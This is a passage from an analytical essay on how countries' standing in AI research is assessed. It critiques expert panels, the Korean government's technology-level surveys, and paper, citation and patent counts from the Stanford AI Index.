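The method persisted after 2000. The National Academies' *Globalization of Materials R&D* (2005) describes the virtual congress and the other tools again, and Shelton (2025) lists on-site reviews by the World Technology Evaluation Center, which resemble the JTEC visits to Japan. The later panel whose subject was closest to AI worked for the US Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

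Helland (2022), in *International Benchmarking Charge*, asked the Department of Energy's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) to identify areas where the United States led or could aspire to lead, and to advise on how to keep good foreign partners. The charge letter in ASCAC (2022) includes AI among the technologies in which the country must have world-leading capabilities. Despite the title, Helland was mostly requesting advice on how to stay ahead. The three National Academies panels had a narrower job and were supposed to leave such advice to others.

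The result was ASCAC's *Can the United States Maintain Its Leadership in High-Performance Computing?* (2023). Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, chaired the 15-member panel. Four members worked abroad, in Britain, Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia. None worked in China, the rival that worried the panel most. At least five of the American members had posts at the department's own laboratories.

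The panel concluded that the United States was "no longer the unambiguous leader", because Japan, the European Union and China had machines as good as the best American ones. It had little direct evidence about China's machines. Chinese researchers were presenting results that required an exascale computer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second, but they didn't disclose what their machines could do, and outsiders could not measure them. The panel called the situation murky but still judged it clear that China had at least caught up. That may well be right, since researchers can't easily fake such results.

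The panel's evidence on research was weaker. To support the claim that China leads in computer science papers, the panel reproduced a table from Wikipedia. The table gives 2020 totals for all scientific papers, 744,042 for China and 624,554 for the United States, with no separate figure for computer science. A virtual congress would have given the panel better evidence of who was doing the best work in the field.

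ASCAC also asked for significantly more money for the programme under discussion. The request may be justified, but people who worked at the programme's laboratories helped write it. The National Science Foundation's rule against members with recent funding would have prevented at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### What is harder in AI

AI has the same problem with secrecy, and it is more widespread. Much of the leading research takes place in companies that publish only what suits them. A professor filling in a virtual congress list will name people whose papers she has read, so researchers drop off the lists when their employers stop publishing, even if they are doing the best work in the field. The lists therefore understate the standing of whichever country has more secretive laboratories.

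Adding company researchers to the panel helps only a little, because they know more about unpublished work but have usually signed agreements not to disclose it. They could give a rating without reasons, but then nobody could check it. It is more honest to ask respondents to mark the topics where they think unpublished work would change their answer. The panel can then report those topics separately, with less confidence.

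It is also hard to find leading AI researchers without a financial interest in the answer, since many work for AI companies, own shares in them or advise them. A company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation may benefit if officials believe a rival country is close behind, while one that is raising money may prefer to look far ahead. Excluding everyone with such interests would remove many of the most knowledgeable people. The panel can instead publish each member's interests and recalculate the virtual congress without respondents who have a large stake. These conflicts of interest matter less if the result hardly changes.

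A virtual congress can overlook recent work because reputations lag behind results. Panelists with established reputations choose similar respondents, who then name people they have heard of. At the 1999 workshop, some participants worried that this would favour an accepted "party line", and one panelist recalled that "we quickly started hitting the same people". The chairs thought the risk was worth taking to reach the most knowledgeable researchers. That was reasonable for mathematics, but in AI the same approach could repeat the mistake of Carbonell's panel, which gave statistical translation a single line shortly before the method took over the field. A panel can ask respondents to name speakers based only on their work in the past two years, and it can reserve some respondent places for people who recently finished their doctorates.

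Perhaps the hardest problem is that experts in a rival country may not be able to speak freely. A researcher in Beijing could get into trouble for telling an American panel that Chinese work is weak, or for revealing that it is stronger than outsiders think. An American with government contracts may be nervous about answering a Chinese survey. The immunology panel kept both its respondents and the people they named anonymous, which is a sensible minimum. But when only four respondents work in China, an official could probably guess who they are.

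It might help if an institution in a third country, such as a Swiss or Singaporean university, ran the poll and published only the totals. The immunologists' experience suggests that the nationality of the person asking makes a difference. Chinese researchers who work abroad can speak more openly, though some have family in China to think about and others left years ago. The National Academies suggested running the same survey in two countries to see whether the results matched. Doing this in the United States and China would be the most informative test, but it would require cooperation between two governments that don't much trust each other.

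## Turning expert judgement into scores and years behind

The National Academies' materials panel scored only one country, and only once. South Korea asks experts every year or two to score five economies (the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and itself), so readers can follow the scores over time.

The Korean surveys express experts' answers in two ways. A country's technology level is its rating as a percentage of the leading country's. Its technology gap is the time experts think it needs to reach the leader's current level. Both figures are largely matters of opinion, though the agencies publish them to one decimal place.

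### The science ministry's assessment

Korea's science ministry assesses the country's technology every two years under the Framework Act on Science and Technology. Asia Business Daily's *The US Leads in Technology Level* describes the method of the 2022 assessment, which covers 136 technologies in 11 fields, including 50 that the government counts as strategic. Analysts study papers and patents from the five economies, and experts answer a Delphi survey.

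In a Delphi survey, the organizers send the same questions to experts who don't meet. They then show the experts how the group answered and ask again, until the answers stabilize. An expert who rated China at 80 and learns that most others said about 90 can change the score or keep it. Lee, Hong and Kim (2014), who reviewed Korean Delphi surveys, see the main advantage as keeping a few authoritative people from dominating. The main drawback is that experts are hard to recruit. Ted Gordon developed a web version in 2006 that takes everyone less time because it collects and processes the answers in real time.

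The rounds bring the answers closer together, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. An expert may move toward the group because the others know something he or she doesn't, or because disagreeing is uncomfortable.

The ministry surveyed 1,180 experts for the 2024 edition, and the results came out in February 2026. The Star's *China extends tech lead over South Korea and surpasses Japan* gives the overall levels. Kwon's *“이차전지마저 밀렸다”… 한·중 기술 격차 더 벌어져* also gives the levels for the strategic technologies.

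| Economy | All technologies, 2022 | All technologies, 2024 | Strategic technologies, 2022 | Strategic technologies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| European Union | 94.7 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 90.5 |
| China | 82.6 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Japan | 86.4 | 86.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| South Korea | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 82.7 |

Over two years, China's overall gap with the United States shrank from 3.0 years to 2.1, and Korea's from 3.2 to 2.8. Korea therefore gained on the United States but fell further behind China, and the Korean press mostly reported the latter.

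The published AI figures are less complete. Shin reports in *중국에 더 밀린 한국, 이차전지도 1위 내줬다…격차 더 벌어져* that the assessment put Korean AI at 80.6% of the American level and 2.1 years behind. According to Kwon, Korea was 1.2 years behind China, which implies China was about 0.9 years behind the United States.

A country's level and its years behind the leader can give different rankings. In semiconductors and displays, Korea was 0.7 years behind the leader and China 0.8, but China's level was slightly higher, at 91.5% to Korea's 91.2%. Differences this small amount to a tie, although a newspaper could report either as a lead.

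Changes in the list of technologies can also look like changes in a country's level. Korea's level in information technology and software fell in the 2022 edition, and the ministry attributed the fall to the many technologies it had added or changed since 2020. That explanation is reasonable, but changes to the list could explain a rise too. A trend is reliable only for technologies that were on the list in both years.

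### The annual survey of AI

The Institute for Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP), a Korean government agency, runs a separate survey every year. It covers AI in much more detail. Bong (2024), in *우리나라 및 주요국 인공지능(AI) 기술수준의 최근 변화 추이*, collected five years of its AI ratings:

| Economy | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
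| China | 88.1 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Europe | 90.1 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| South Korea | 81.6 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Japan | 86.4 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 |

The institute carried out the 2022 edition in 2023 and published it in February 2024, so these ratings don't cover the models of the past three years.

China and Europe tied on the survey's overall score in 2022, but they had markedly different strengths across the three stages it rates, which are basic research, applied research and commercialization. Europe led in basic research, with 95.7 to China's 92.0, while China led in commercialization, with 92.9 to Europe's 88.8. The overall score is the plain average of the three stages, to within a tenth of a point, so the tie depends on giving basic research and commercialization equal weight. For someone who wants to know about research, only the basic research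 score is relevant, and the experts put Europe ahead of China on it in all five years.

This is hard to reconcile with the citation counts of Murdick and colleagues, in which China passed the European Union in highly cited AI papers in 2015. "Europe" may include Britain in the Korean survey, which would explain a little of the discrepancy. The experts may also have been slow to revise their opinion of Chinese universities, or they may have valued European work that attracts fewer citations. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

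The institute also publishes technology gaps for three parts of AI, which it calls learning, single and composite intelligence. "Single" seems to mean one ability at a time, such as vision or language, and "composite" several together. These are the estimated years behind the United States in 2018 and 2022:

| Economy | Learning | Single | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 → 0.9 | 1.2 → 0.3 | 1.9 → 1.3 |
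| Europe | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 1.5 → 0.5 |
| South Korea | 2.0 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| Japan | 1.9 → 1.7 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 0.9 |

China was close behind the United States in single intelligence but last of the five in composite intelligence. An overall score would also hide this difference, which could matter a great deal if the field moves toward systems that combine abilities.

Some of the changes are too sudden to be believable, though. Europe's gap with the United States in composite intelligence fell from 1.5 years to 0.5 between 2018 and 2019, then stayed at 0.5 for three years. For that to happen, Europe would have had to make about two years' progress in one year and then immediately slow to the American pace. China's gap in single intelligence followed the same pattern, falling from 1.2 years to 0.3 and staying there. Korea's level rose 7.3 points between 2018 and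 2022, and 5.8 of those points came in the first year.

China made an even bigger jump between 2016 and 2018. An earlier article by Bong gives its 2016 score as 71.8, the lowest of the five, with Korea at 73.9. By 2018 China had reached 88.1, a gain of 16.3 points in two years, compared with 4.4 in the next four. Chinese AI did improve quickly in this period, and the government announced a national AI plan in 2017. But a change in the respondents, the questions or China's reputation could also have produced much of the jump. The later scores are probably more comparable with one another than with those from 2016 or 2018.

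### Cho's panel and the problem of survey error

Ilgu Cho, who worked at the same institute, criticised ordinary expert surveys in *인공지능 분야에 대한 국가 기술수준 다차원 평가 실증 연구* (2018). He wrote that only about 10% of the experts typically reply and that many don't understand how to score. He put the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers scatter around the average, at about 10 percentage points.

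If the respondents are a random sample, a score's margin of error is about two standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of answers. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 4 points either way for 25 answers, 2 points for 100, and 1 point for 400.

The fall in China's AI rating from 93.3 to 92.5 could easily be noise by this standard. If 100 experts had answered in each year, the margin of error on the change would be nearly 3 points. Bong attributes the general decline in 2022 to the United States pulling away, which may be right, since the other four economies all fell together. But if the same experts rated all four, a slightly harsher group of respondents would have had the same effect. We would need tens of thousands of answers to be confident that the difference between China's 92.5 and Europe's 92.4 was real.

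The ministry's assessment has the same difficulty. Its 1,180 experts, spread evenly over 136 technologies, come to about nine each, which gives a margin of roughly 7 points for a single technology. AI is one of 12 strategic fields that share 50 technologies, so its score may rest on about 35 experts and have a margin of around 3 points. These margins would be somewhat smaller if experts answered for several technologies. The Delphi rounds would also make them look smaller by pulling the answers together, but much of that reduction is not real, because the answers are no longer independent once experts have seen one another's.

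Low response is a worse problem than scatter because a larger survey doesn't fix it. Suppose an agency invites 1,000 experts to rate a country, and the 100 who reply give it 90 on average. If the other 900 would have given it 85 on average, the true average is 85.5. Inviting 10,000 experts would make the estimate more precise, but if they responded in the same way, it would still be about 4.5 points too high.

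Cho replaced the survey with a workshop of about ten AI specialists from companies, universities and research institutes. A professional facilitator led them through a long discussion of each country's products, people, business environment and public research spending until they agreed on scores. In a workshop, participants can at least ask what the scale means and challenge implausible answers.

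Cho then compared the panel's ranking with two others. One used papers from 2005 to 2016 in Scopus, a commercial index, and scored countries on the number of papers and citations per paper. The other used patent applications at the offices of all five economies over the same years. It scored countries on the number of patents, citations per patent, and the number of patent families, which are groups of filings for the same invention in different countries.

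| Evidence | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | US | EU | China | Japan | Korea |
| Papers | US | EU | China | Japan | Korea |
| Patents | US | EU | Japan | Korea | China |

Cho was too generous in considering the results consistent and the panel reliable. The three rankings agree on the first two places, but China is third in two of them and last in the other. Cho based the panel's reliability partly on its members' good score for agreement, which is a weak test because the facilitator's job was to produce agreement. Ten people in a room can also follow the most senior of them, which Delphi surveys are designed to prevent.

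The match between the panel's ratings and the papers is better evidence. It still doesn't show that the patent ranking is wrong about China, because researchers know the literature much better than they know patents, and their ratings may partly reflect the literature. The patent ranking may also differ because it rewarded inventions that companies protect abroad, which is a useful sign of commercial strength but not of research quality.

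The panel rated Korea near the world's best in some language and speech technology because Korean researchers specialize in Korean, a strength that a count would probably not have shown. Whether this should raise Korea's standing depends on what "language technology" means, since Korea could lead the world in processing Korean without leading in methods that work for every language.

On a small budget, a workshop like Cho's is probably better than a survey that nine out of ten people ignore. It would be more convincing if the members wrote down their scores privately before the discussion and the organizers published the scores from before and after. Readers could then see how much the members had disagreed and who had changed their scores.

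### What a percentage of the leader means

China's technology level of 92.5% has no unit, and it doesn't mean that China has 92.5% as many good researchers as the United States or that its models answer 92.5% as many questions correctly. Two experts with identical views of Chinese AI could give it 95 and 80 because they use the scale differently. The number is most useful for comparing countries that the same people rated at the same time.

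A country's level falls if the country improves more slowly than the leader, so Chinese AI could have improved a lot in 2022 and still lost 0.8 points.

The more serious limitation is that no country can score above 100. If the form fixes the United States at 100 as the leader, an expert who thinks China is ahead can only call them equal. Suppose five of ten experts would rate China at 95 and the other five at 107. The average is 101, which puts China in front. If the form caps scores at 100, the second group writes 100, the average drops to 97.5, and the United States appears to lead. The cap does the most harm when the race is close, because experts are then most likely to disagree about who is ahead.

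Choosing the leader again in every round and for every technology lets the results show one country overtaking another, as the Korean ministry's results for rechargeable batteries did. In 2022 Korea was first and China was 0.9 years behind, but in 2024 China was first and Korea was 0.2 years behind. A form that had fixed Korea as the leader, at 100, could have shown China drawing level but not passing it.

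The IITP survey defines the leader as whichever country has the best technology at the time, so China could take the top place in AI, though it had not done so through 2022. An agency could make such a change easier to spot by asking each expert to name the leader before giving any scores, and publishing the share who named each country. A rise from 10% to 40% naming China would be an early warning, even if the United States still scored 100.

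### Why "years behind" is a forecast

The technology gap, expressed in years, is easier to grasp than a percentage, but it is a forecast. When the IITP's experts put Korea 1.3 years behind in learning intelligence in 2022, they were predicting that Korea would reach the 2022 American level around early 2024. The United States would have advanced by then, so the figure doesn't mean that Korea would catch up in 1.3 years. China's gap in the same area was 0.9 years in 2020, 2021 and 2022. If the experts were right each time, China was advancing at the same pace as the United States.

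A prediction depends on what the expert expects to happen. An expert who expects China to have trouble buying advanced chips will predict a longer gap than one who doesn't, even if they agree about Chinese research today. Predictions also depend on expected budgets and on whether the expert thinks American companies will keep publishing their methods.

A survey could instead ask when the leader was where the follower is now. The answer can be very different, because the leader may have needed three years of failed experiments to cover a distance that a follower who knows which approach works can cover in one. For AI models, analysts can calculate this lag from test scores and release dates without asking anyone's opinion. Korean officials have begun to use such scores too. Ahn (2026) reports that in November a science ministry official described the gap using the score of each country's best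 model, with 63 points for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for Korea.

One advantage of forecasts over percentages is that someone can check them later. The agency could show the next round's experts the old prediction and ask whether the country had reached the old American level on time. If experts regularly predicted 1.3 years and the country took two, readers would know how to adjust the next forecast.

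A gap in years also depends on how fast the field moves, so a one-year gap in AI isn't equivalent to a one-year gap in bridge building. In the IITP's 2021 results for AI, China was 6.7 points and 0.8 years behind, or about 8 points per year. In the ministry's overall results for 2024, China was 13.2 points and 2.1 years behind, or about 6 points per year. The ratios may differ because AI moves faster than the average technology, or only because the two groups of experts used the scales differently.

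### Shared fears and convenient answers

Korean agencies run all these surveys, and most of the respondents are presumably Korean. Home bias would lead them to rate Korea too high, but they may also share a fear of China that leads them to rate Korea too low or China too high. If everyone makes the same mistake, a larger sample won't correct it, and a second Delphi round could make them more certain of it. Each edition may also influence the next, since by 2024 many respondents had probably read that China had overtaken Korea in 2022.

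Experts also have practical reasons to voice concern. The Korea Evaluation Institute of Industrial Technology (KEIT) runs a third survey, and its report, *2023년 산업기술수준조사 결과보고서* (2024), lists one purpose as finding weak fields that the government should support early. A respondent who works in such a field has something to gain from calling it weak. The American companies and universities that answered the Commerce Department's questionnaire in the 1990s had a similar incentive.

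Once the figures are public, newspapers and officials soon use them to argue for more funding. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Korea falls behind China in technology as science talent base weakens* (2026) used the 2024 results to call for tax relief and more public support for research. A year earlier the science minister had made a similar case for AI, according to the Asia Business Daily headline *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe... Radical Support Needed"*. For 2022, the IITP's experts had estimated a much smaller gap, putting Korea half a year behind Europe in composite intelligence, 0.3 years behind in learning, and slightly ahead in single intelligence.

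Fear doesn't fully explain the experts' pessimism, however, because KEIT's respondents had the same reasons for gloom and were much more optimistic. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US* reports that KEIT surveyed 2,722 experts in 2023 and found a gap of 0.9 years. The ministry's assessment for 2022 had put Korea 3.2 years behind. Both figures may be reasonable, since KEIT covered only industrial technologies, where Korea is strong, and surveyed people who work in those industries. But politicians can cite an official survey to support either a small gap or a large one.

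The IITP's AI series is also favourable to Korea in one respect, since it shows Korea improving faster than any of the others between 2018 and 2022 and overtaking Japan. The survey's finding that Korea has improved a lot but is still behind may well be true, but it is also the most convenient one for an agency that plans and evaluates public research. The best check would be to ask experts in Japan or Europe the same questions and see whether they give similar scores, since they have less reason to care how Korea compares with China.

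## Counting papers, citations and patents

Assessors count papers and citations mainly because anyone with the same database and rules can repeat the count, whereas nobody can check an expert's score of 92.5 by repeating the steps that led to it. But the results depend heavily on the rules and on gaps in the data. One such gap made Chinese AI papers look above average in citations in 2024, when they were probably below average.

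### How the indicators work

The simplest indicator is a country's share of the world's papers, which measures how much research it does, regardless of quality. The share depends on how the assessor credits joint papers. Full counting gives every country on a paper one whole credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them. Suppose the world produces ten papers, of which six are Chinese, two are American, and two are by equal numbers of Chinese and American authors. Full counting gives China eight credits and the United States four, while fractional counting gives them seven and three.

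| Method | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting, as a share of papers | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Full counting, as a share of credits | 8 of 12 (67%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Fractional counting | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Stanford HAI's published shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of credits, as in the second row. Fractional counting, which Hung uses, is a fairer way to divide the world's research among countries. Full counting is better for showing how many papers a country had any part in, but it favours countries that collaborate a lot.

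A country's share of citations takes some account of influence. Dividing it by the country's share of papers gives its relative citation impact:

relative citation impact = (country's citations ÷ country's papers) ÷ (world's citations ÷ world's papers) = share of citations ÷ share of papers

A score of 1 is the world average. A country with 10% of the papers and 15% of the citations scores 1.5, so its papers receive, on average, 50% more citations than the world average.

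Average citations per paper can mislead when countries specialise in different subfields. Suppose the average vision paper receives 20 citations and the average robotics paper five. One country publishes 80 vision papers and 20 robotics papers, another does the reverse, and every paper receives the average number of citations for its subfield. The first country's papers average 17 citations and the second's eight, although neither country does better work. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its subfield, which gives both countries a score of 1.

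The assessor also has to choose a citation window, the period after publication during which citations count. For example, one paper might receive ten citations in each of its first two years and two a year after that, while another receives 2, 4, 15, 20 and 25 in its first five years. The first paper leads by 20 to 6 over two years, but the second leads by 66 to 26 over five. Short windows favour fashionable topics, but assessors can't use a long window to judge recent work because not enough time has passed.

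Finally, an assessor can count only the most-cited papers, such as the top 1% or the top 100. Ordinary papers don't dilute this indicator, but it ignores nearly everything a country publishes.

### A sudden jump in the scores

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers papers published through 2023, and the 2026 edition adds 2024. Dividing the published shares gives these scores:

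| | Papers, 2023 | Citations, 2023 | Relative citation impact, 2023 | Papers, 2024 | Citations, 2024 | Relative citation impact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 22.6% | 0.97 | 17.8% | 20.6% | 1.16 |
| United States | 9.2% | 13.0% | 1.42 | 7.3% | 12.6% | 1.73 |
| Europe | 15.2% | 20.9% | 1.37 | 11.1% | 19.5% | 1.76 |
| Unknown country | 20.7% | 7.5% | 0.37 | 39.3% | – | – |

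On these figures, Chinese papers went from slightly below the world average to 16% above it in a single year, and American and European papers improved even more. All three can rise relative to the average only if other papers fall, and those that fell were mostly papers with no recorded country.

Papers with no recorded country made up 21% of the total in 2023 and received less than 8% of the citations. In 2024 they made up 39%, which Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects a change in the database's records. When the database stops recording a country for many little-cited papers, every country's share of papers falls by much more than its share of citations, so every country's score goes up.

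Leaving these papers out removes most of the jump. The 2026 edition gives no citation share for them, so the 2024 scores below assume that these papers were as poorly cited, relative to their number, as in 2023.

| | Share of papers with a known country, 2023 | Same, 2024 | Relative citation impact, 2023 | Same, 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| United States | 11.6% | 12.0% | 1.22 | 1.23 |
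| Europe | 19.2% | 18.2% | 1.18 | 1.25 |

Very little changed between the two years. Stanford HAI describes a falling American share of papers, but that share rose slightly among papers whose country is known. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate for China were off by a fair amount. China would reach a score of 1 only if papers of unknown country had received almost 30% of all citations in 2024, about four times their share in 2023.

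A new definition of AI doesn't explain the jump. The 2025 edition counted about 242,700 AI papers for 2023. The 2026 edition counts 257,900 for 2024 and reports this as an increase of 6.3%, which implies almost exactly the same total for 2023.

Other figures for 2024 also look wrong. Among papers with a known affiliation, the universities' share fell in a year from 84% to 55% for China and from 76% to 51% for the United States. The number of conference papers fell from roughly 83,000 to 62,000, although attendance at the major AI conferences was rising. Research habits don't change fast enough to explain these shifts. Both editions use OpenAlex, and Hung passes on a warning from the OECD that updates and format changes have affected its data. He also reports that only about 51% of AI papers in OpenAlex have any affiliation data.

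Comparing the two countries directly is safer because the world average cancels out. The average American paper received 1.45 times as many citations as the average Chinese paper in 2023 and 1.49 times as many in 2024. Missing country data would distort this ratio only if the missing papers from one country were cited more or less heavily than those from the other.

AI Index (2021), which used an older database, Microsoft Academic Graph, gives a similar result. China had 18.0% of AI journal papers in 2020 and 20.7% of journal citations, while the United States had 12.3% and 19.8%. The United States therefore had about 1.4 times as many citations per paper as China. China had just overtaken the United States in total journal citations for the first time, but it did so by publishing more papers, and it seems to have gained little per paper since.

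### The hundred most-cited papers

The United States still has more of each year's 100 most cited papers than any other country, but its lead has shrunk from 31 papers to five. The last row of this table counts papers from companies alone, in any country.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| Companies | 17 | 19 | 7 | 6 |

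The American decline did more to close the gap than the Chinese rise, and nearly all of China's gain came in the last year. With so few papers, some of the movement is due to chance.

Even so, both countries contributed to more of the top 100 papers than expected from their output. The United States has about 12% of papers with a known country but contributed to 46 of the top 100, nearly four times the expected number. China contributed to 41, about 1.4 times the expected number, although its average paper is probably cited less than the world average.

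Compiling the list involves some judgment. Stanford HAI starts with the 150 most-cited papers of each year in OpenAlex, consults two other databases, and cuts the list to 100 after a review. It also assigns organizations to the country of their headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. Counting by the laboratory's location would probably narrow the American lead further and might well reverse it.

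Company secrecy, by contrast, lowers the American count more than the Chinese one, because companies wrote 16.5% of American AI papers in 2023 but only 8.0% of Chinese ones. Stanford HAI says that many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose less when they do. The number of company papers fell by 11 between 2021 and 2024, while the American total fell by 18. Most of the missing company papers were probably American, since many leading AI companies are, and if so, secrecy could explain more than half of the American decline.

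Even when companies do publish papers, citations can be a poor measure of their research strength. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited papers of 2023, although it omits the model's size and most details of its training. Many researchers probably cited the report because they had used or tested the model, so the citations reflect the product's popularity more than what they learned from the report.

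Hiring by technology companies, like secrecy, can lower a country's position in these counts. Hung cites research showing that highly cited academics are especially likely to move to such companies, and that their papers then become less novel and attract fewer citations. This can happen even when the companies are the country's own and the academics still live and work there.

### Citations from home

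Home bias affects citations as well as virtual congresses. Researchers hear about their colleagues' work at seminars and find it easier to follow work from laboratories they know. Even if researchers everywhere favor work from their own country to the same degree, large countries will still benefit more.

When authors favor papers from their own country, a large country can score higher on citation impact only because it has more authors. Suppose the world produces 100 equally good papers, 40 in one large country and ten in each of six small ones, and every author is three times as likely to cite a given paper from home as one from abroad. Authors in the large country then give two-thirds of their citations to papers from home, and authors in the small countries give a third of theirs to the large country. The large country gets 47% of the citations with 40% of the papers, a relative citation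 impact of 1.17, while each small country scores 0.89.

China has by far the largest share of AI papers, so this effect probably raises its score. Leaving out domestic citations would overcorrect for it. In the example, a paper from the large country can draw foreign citations from only 60 papers, compared with 90 for a paper from a small country. The large country's papers would each receive about a fifth fewer foreign citations, even though they are just as good.

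Counting only citations from third countries is fairer, because authors in one small country cite the large country's papers and those of other small countries at the same rate. The virtual congress had the same problem with fairness, and using experts from third countries was the best remedy there too.

Third countries aren't always neutral, though. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They counted how often each pair of countries wrote papers together and cited each other, then compared these counts with thousands of links in randomized networks. Each country kept roughly its real totals in those networks. Two countries that cite each other less than they do in the randomized networks therefore have a weaker connection than their output would predict.

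The United States and China collaborated with and cited each other less than expected, and the shortfall widened between 2000 and 2021, even though the total numbers of collaborations and citations grew. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. British citations would therefore tend to overstate the strength of American research, and South Korean citations might do the same for Chinese research.

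Gallo and colleagues also found that six major countries, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel, had grown closer to both the United States and China. An assessor looking for reasonably neutral citations could start with those. The study adds together the citations in both directions and doesn't measure how often researchers cite their own country, so it can't show whether American researchers ignore good Chinese work or vice versa.

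In the study, the European Union (with Britain) had more international collaborations than either the United States or China. This may also help explain why Europe scores as high as the United States in relative citation impact, because joint papers tend to attract more citations and full counting gives each country involved full credit for them.

### Papers that are late, missing or in the wrong year

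Citations take time to build up, so Stanford HAI warns that its top-100 lists may change. So far the national counts have barely changed. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the American count for 2022 fell from 59 to 58, and the counts for 2021 and 2023 stayed the same. This may be because the counts settle quickly or because Stanford HAI reused most of the earlier lists.

Publication dates can also skew citation comparisons. AI researchers usually post a preprint first and publish the conference or journal version later. Stanford HAI dates a paper by its most recent version, so a preprint from early 2023 with a conference version in 2024 counts as a 2024 paper. It has had an extra year to collect citations compared with papers that first appeared in 2024. This favours countries whose researchers post preprints earlier.

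A database that covers journals better than conferences gives a poor picture of AI research, because much of the best work appears at conferences. Of the AI papers in Stanford HAI's 2024 data, 47% were in journals, 23.5% at conferences and about 24% in preprint collections. The conference share was 34% a year earlier, and part of the drop is probably due to conference papers listed under the wrong heading. An assessor can test a database's coverage by checking how many of the papers in a few leading conferences' programmes appear in it with the right countries attached.

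Stanford HAI counts only papers in English, so its count understates how much research China publishes. Leaving out Chinese-language papers probably matters less for measuring influence, since few researchers outside China read them.

### Papers written with AI

Counting papers made sense partly because writing one took a lot of work. It is becoming less work because AI can now do much of the writing. If researchers in one country use AI to write twice as many papers while output elsewhere stays the same, that country's share of the world's papers will rise, even if its researchers have no more good ideas than before.

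Selective conferences can limit the damage by accepting no more papers than before, although their reviewers have to find the good ones among many more submissions. Preprint collections don't cap the number of papers they accept.

Citation counts will also become less reliable, because every extra paper adds references. A group that uses AI to write dozens of papers can cite its own earlier work in all of them. Relative citation impact offers some protection, since a country that publishes thousands of rarely cited papers lowers its own average. But that drop would look the same as a decline in the quality of the country's good research.

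The figures for 2024 mostly predate this problem. Assessors who use data from 2026 onward will need to rely more on top-tier papers and less on total paper counts. They could also ask experts to read a random sample of each country's papers, which is slow but gives results that are hard to inflate by publishing more papers.

### Patents

China's lead is largest in patents. Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010. Stanford HAI assigns 74.2% of them to China, 12.1% to the United States and 3.0% to Europe. The American share was 42.8% in 2015.

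"China" here means the Chinese patent office. Stanford HAI counts each invention once and assigns it to the office that first granted a patent on it, wherever the inventors live. If a Korean company's American patent is granted before its Korean one, the invention counts as American. Likewise, a foreign company's invention counts as Chinese if its first patent is granted in China. The results therefore depend partly on how fast each office works and where companies file first.

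A patent is also weak evidence of research strength, because an invention has to be new but doesn't have to be important. Many AI patents apply known methods to a particular product. Stanford HAI's examples include a Chinese system that divides computing power among online services and an American system that maps hazards near critical infrastructure. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind technology, which reflects Danish industry more than Danish AI research.

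Adjusting for population creates new oddities. South Korea leads with 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people, but Luxembourg is second with 12.3, ahead of China (7.0) and the United States (4.7). Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so its rank is based on roughly 80 patents.

Counting citations between patents gives a very different result from counting grants. American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Stanford HAI contrasts the 51.9% with the American share of grants, 12.1%, but this exaggerates the difference because the 12.1% is for 2024 alone, while the citations are to patents from all 15 years, including years when the American share was much higher. Most Chinese patents are recent and have had little time to be cited.

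A better comparison accounts for the age of the patents. Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American patents and 44% of Chinese ones are still uncited after about ten years. By this measure, the typical American patent is more useful to later inventors.

Even this comparison probably favours the United States. American applicants must by law disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, so American patents tend to have long reference lists. Since most patent citations are domestic, an American patent is more likely to be cited by another patent from its own country. Citations between the two countries favour China, as American patents often cite Chinese ones but Chinese patents rarely cite American ones. Long American reference lists may explain this too, but the pattern would be surprising if Chinese inventions had no influence abroad.

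A country's rank depends heavily on which patent indicator is used. Cho's ranking for 2005–2016 put China last of five economies, while a simple count of grants now puts it first by a factor of six. Both results are weak evidence of which country does the best research. Patents are mainly useful for studying where companies expect to make money from AI.

### Following trends and starting them

Two countries can have the same number of citations even if one started new lines of research and the other joined promising ones early and in large numbers. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two contributions in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, using tens of millions of papers from all the sciences since 1990.

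Their first measure, emergence, identifies who is working in areas that are about to grow:

1. A program builds a map of scientific concepts, placing them close together if they are linked through the same papers and scientists.
2. It searches the map for areas where concepts are moving closer together, the number of papers is growing faster and faster, and there is already a substantial amount of work. Each area consists of a keyword and its 24 nearest neighbours.
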